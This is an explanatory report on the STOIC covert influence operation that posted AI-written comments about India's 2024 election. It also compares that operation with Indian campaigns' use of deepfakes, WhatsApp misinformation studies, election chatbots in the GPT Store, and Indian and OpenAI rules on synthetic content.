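None of these Indian news stories quotes a response from Congress, the Election Commission or the Israeli embassy in New Delhi, and no public reply from any of them is known. Israel's embassy in Ottawa did pass on a denial when Canadian journalists asked about the campaign there. Congress's apparent silence is little evidence of whether it had hired STOIC, because the accusation came after campaigning had ended, the post on X did not name the party, and reporters may not have asked for comment.

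Kerala Kaumudi wrote that Chandrasekhar had "rolled out plans" for an inquiry. The statement PTI carried says only that the matter "needs to be" investigated, without naming an agency or a date. Chandrasekhar did not return as a minister in the government Modi formed in June. There is no known public record of an inquiry, though an agency could have conducted one without announcing it.

There is little more in the parliamentary record. The closest known question is from 2 August 2024, when Sumitra Balmik, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government had a mechanism for flagging fake and AI-generated content. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Integration of AI in Public Service Delivery* (2024) reproduces the question, which was about AI in general, including guidelines for its ethical use and support for Indian companies building their own language models.

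## What does the case add to the debate over AI and elections in India?

STOIC made unusual use of AI in the 2024 election, writing short English comments and posting them under invented identities. Indian parties and their contractors mostly used AI to make audio and video, often under their own names. Research and regulation in India have focused on audio and video, so they offer little guidance on how common operations like STOIC's are or how to stop them.

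### How Indian campaigns used AI

In January 2024, a deepfake video of Muthuvel Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, was played at a conference of his party's youth wing. A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Karunanidhi's party had authorised the video. The next month, a rival party posted an audio clip in the voice of its own late leader, Jayalalithaa.

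Vandinika Shukla and the security technologist Bruce Schneier describe both cases in PBS's *India's latest election embraced AI technology* (2024) and judge that AI did more good than harm. Voters received phone calls about local issues from AI imitations of local politicians. BJP workers commissioned WhatsApp videos that told individual voters about the government benefits they had received. The translation tool Bhashini produced voiceovers of Modi's speeches in eight languages, including Tamil and Bengali. There was also plenty of satire. Congress put Modi's face and a clone of his voice into a music video called "Chor" (thief), and Modi cheerfully shared an AI-made clip of himself dancing.

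Shukla and Schneier's case is strongest on translation, which helps people who don't speak Hindi to follow a national campaign. It is weaker on the phone calls, because a politician's consent to an AI imitation doesn't mean the voter who answers knows about it. They also suggest that the BJP's failure to win its predicted majority highlights AI's potential to help democracy, but we can learn very little from the result about what AI did.

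Gupta and Mathews (2024) saw more to worry about. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* describes doctored videos in which the Bollywood actors Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan appeared to criticise Modi and endorse Congress. Another clip, which circulated before the election ended, showed Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister. One AI expert received many requests from politicians for unethical deepfakes. Some wanted fake recordings of opponents making gaffes, while others wanted fake videos of their own candidates so they could discredit any genuine damaging footage that came out later. The expert refused these requests, but other suppliers may have accepted them.

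Gupta and Mathews still conclude that AI mostly amplified existing campaign methods, and they expect it to need stricter regulation as it improves. The amount parties spent on authorised AI content is uncertain. Shukla and Schneier say they spent an estimated $50 million, while Gupta and Mathews give the same figure as a projection from before the vote.

STOIC's comments do not fit easily into this argument. A common test for a deepfake is whether the person shown consented, but STOIC invented its personas, so there was no real person who could consent. Fact-checking doesn't help much either, because the deception was about who was speaking.

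The case supports one side of a related debate over whether content is harder to make or to distribute. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a working paper on WhatsApp in rural India by the computer scientist Kiran Garimella, argues that distribution matters more. The BJP spent over a decade building a network of "IT cells" that produce and circulate political content, without using generative AI. STOIC had the AI but almost no audience. The fake Bollywood endorsements had an advantage in distribution over STOIC's comments because they relied on the fame of real people.

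### What the measurements cover

Gupta and Mathews report two findings that support the view that AI played a minor part in the misinformation of 2024. Garimella and the political scientist Simon Chauchard manually checked 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages from a study of 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. About 1% of the messages, or roughly 19, contained AI-generated content. Project Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking effort, found that 2% of the election stories it reviewed concerned deepfakes or other AI-generated content. Most of the rest of the misleading material was cheapfakes, which are simple edits, false captions and footage out of context.

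Garimella studied data that about 400 volunteers donated from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups, which held over a million pieces of content. He examined some 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 and found that fewer than a dozen were AI-generated. These included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular monk abusing Muslims. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and the collection ended about six months before voting began.

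Evidence from the election campaign supports this. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which Indian fact-checkers set up in March 2024, invited the public to send in suspicious audio and video over WhatsApp and received hundreds of files. Its head, Pamposh Raina, said in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that most of the manipulation used simple methods. But the unit said in ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections* (2024) that many videos combined ordinary footage with an AI-made voice, and that it classed these as cheapfakes. A count of deepfakes alone can therefore miss a fair amount of AI use.

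None of these projects was likely to find anything like STOIC's comments. The WhatsApp studies did not cover X, where OpenAI's one India example appeared, and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit did not review text. Fact-checkers check factual claims, not opinions such as "the BJP has failed India."

Studying only viral messages excludes even more. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Nemani and Garimella, analysed a much larger collection from Uttar Pradesh. Between April and September 2024, 3,127 people donated more than 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups. WhatsApp had marked only 55,936 of the messages, about 1%, as viral. A study restricted to viral messages therefore leaves out the other 99%, and would probably miss content like STOIC's, which almost nobody passed on.

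Even a researcher who read STOIC's comments might not have recognised them as AI-generated. Garimella found no AI-written text and offered two possible explanations: AI was still poor at Hindi, or people cannot reliably tell AI text from human text. The first would apply less as the models improved, but the second is a lasting problem, because an AI-generated picture may contain a mangled hand or a blurred mouth, while a few fluent sentences about a political party usually contain no such flaws.

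The two percentages are fairly good evidence that AI fakes did not dominate what went viral or what fact-checkers reviewed, but they don't show how many other firms like STOIC, if any, were working on the election.

The newer study helps explain why STOIC had so little success. In a sample of all the viral messages and a random 5% of the others, Nemani and Garimella found that 56% were images or videos. Political content was especially likely to be visual. Only about a tenth of the groups were explicitly political, so much of the political material reached people in groups of relatives, friends or colleagues. STOIC's English replies to politicians' posts on X had no pictures and came from strangers, whom readers had less reason to trust. The paper's main results concern topics, formats and links with television news rather than the share of messages made with AI, so it does not update the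 1% figure.

### The chatbots in OpenAI's own store

OpenAI's rules also applied to Indians who campaigned openly, but its enforcement looked worse in their case. For example, BOOM's Decode project found at least eight election chatbots in the GPT Store, where OpenAI lets users share custom versions of ChatGPT.

These chatbots were easy to use. When a reporter asked one called Election Pundit for a BJP advertisement mocking the opposition alliance, the chatbot proposed a parody cookery show in which the opposition's leaders keep changing the recipe. Another, ElectionGPT, suggested hashtags for a campaign against the BJP's handling of the Covid pandemic. A third, Fraud Kejri, impersonated Arvind Kejriwal, then chief minister of Delhi, and made fun of his record. Some of the chatbots also got facts wrong. One stated that the party Bharat Rashtra Samithi had received no money from electoral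 bonds, a way of donating to parties, although the party had cashed in bonds worth 12.1 billion rupees.

After Decode contacted OpenAI, the company quickly removed Fraud Kejri, and within a week ElectionGPT was answering a similar request with a notice about staying neutral. A spokesperson told Decode that OpenAI had removed the chatbots that violated its policies on impersonation and campaigning.

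OpenAI used its own data to catch a covert operation but missed several chatbots in its own store whose names advertised their purpose. Most likely, its investigators were looking for organised deception and paid less attention to ordinary rule-breaking. Outsiders could find the chatbots because the store was public. They cannot search private ChatGPT conversations for operations like STOIC's, for good privacy reasons, so India has to rely on OpenAI's own enforcement where outsiders are least able to check it.

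### Would India's rules have caught the comments?

In March 2024, shortly before the election, MeitY issued an advisory that required companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Companies also had to warn users that the models could be wrong, embed metadata in AI-generated content to make it traceable, and ensure that their systems did not threaten the integrity of the electoral process. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, linked the advisory to a row over Google's Gemini chatbot, which had answered a journalist's question about whether Modi's policies were fascist. The group also doubted that the existing rules for online platforms covered AI models. The government withdrew the advisory two weeks after issuing it, amid concern that it would stifle innovation.

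These requirements would have been little use against STOIC. The permission requirement applied to companies releasing models, and STOIC was a customer. Metadata can stay attached to an image file, but it is lost when someone copies text into a reply box. The clause on electoral integrity came closest to being useful, but complying with it would have required OpenAI to look for covert operations among its users, which it was already doing.

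The Election Commission warned political parties against using AI to make deepfakes. Gupta and Mathews write that it otherwise largely depended on technology companies to regulate themselves, partly because the code of ethics for platforms was voluntary. STOIC was not a party, and its comments were not deepfakes. If a party had hired the firm, the Commission might have been able to discipline that party, but it would first have needed to prove who the client was, which nobody has done. The Commission was still raising the subject of AI in July 2026, when Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi told a conference of its media officers that AI, deepfakes and synthetic content were eroding trust in institutions, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026).

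India's current rules are much stricter. On 10 February 2026, MeitY amended the Information Technology Rules, which set out the duties of online platforms, with effect from 20 February. Platforms must label permitted "synthetically generated information" clearly and prominently. Those with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Platforms that don't comply can lose their protection from liability for what users post.

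The definition, however, covers only audio and visual material that looks real and depicts a person or event. The law firm Freshfields points out in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) that this excludes AI-written text. Platforms would therefore not have to label STOIC's comments if it posted them today.

Many of STOIC's personas, however, had AI-generated profile pictures, and a realistic photograph of a person who does not exist seems to fit the definition well. If the rules had been in force in 2024 and a platform had applied them to profile pictures, its checks might have flagged these. STOIC would have lied when asked whether the pictures were synthetic, so flagging them would have depended on the platform's detection tools. The operators could also have left the pictures out, as some of the network's Canadian accounts did.

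Unlawful text can still be removed. The 2026 amendments cut the time a platform has to comply with a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. The government has two legal routes, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026): Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows blocking orders on specified grounds, and Section 79 targets unlawful content. Both work the same whether the author is in Tel Aviv or Delhi, since the order goes to the platform. But someone has to notice the post first, and criticising the BJP is legal. A power broad enough to remove such comments on sight would also remove those of many real voters, and it would be used by a government run by the party they were criticising.

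Jitin Prasada, minister of state at MeitY, told the Lok Sabha in August 2026 that the government was conscious of threats from synthetic "audio, video and text", but the measures he listed were the same labelling and removal rules (Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026)). Later that month, an official said MeitY might introduce a rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories or risk legal action (Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026)). Such a rule would give future advisories more force than the March 2024 one had, but their usefulness against a network like STOIC's would depend on what MeitY told platforms to look for.

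Parliament has taken up AI more broadly. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology held five hearings with officials from ministries including MeitY, Home Affairs and Defence before presenting its report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), on 30 March. The Election Commission is not on the list of witnesses, and no chapter is devoted to elections. According to the report, about 0.2% of the 103.7 billion rupees budgeted over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, is for "Safe & Trusted AI".

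Leaving text out of the labelling rules is defensible, because platforms cannot reliably detect AI writing and a label on every comment polished with a chatbot would soon be meaningless. Shared portraits, batches of new registrations and abrupt changes of subject exposed STOIC's accounts, and a platform can look for these signs without knowing how the text was written. Meta already does this under its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A law requiring platforms to do the same, and to tell the Election Commission about networks aimed at Indian voters, would address operations like STOIC's more directly than a label.

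### Do OpenAI's 2026 safeguards apply to India?

OpenAI now bans the use of its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and the ban has no geographical limit. It fits STOIC's India comments better than the earlier rule about building campaign applications, and it also covers some of what Indian parties did openly in 2024. A party that used ChatGPT to write thousands of personalised appeals would break the rule, though it could still use it to translate a speech. Parties can also go to other suppliers, and several Indian start-ups already sell them cloned voices and faces.

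OpenAI's practical help for voters is much narrower. ChatGPT shows live vote counts for elections in the United States and Brazil, and detailed registration and polling information for the United States. OpenAI also offers free security tools to American election authorities and makers of voting systems. It names no equivalent for India, where voters get its general promise of web answers with links to sources.

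Indian fact-checkers can benefit from one of the newer measures. OpenAI now adds an invisible watermark to images made with its tools, and is previewing a public website where anyone can check a picture for it. The watermark can survive a screenshot, so it could be useful for checking images that circulate on WhatsApp. The website does not check text, so it could not have identified STOIC's comments.
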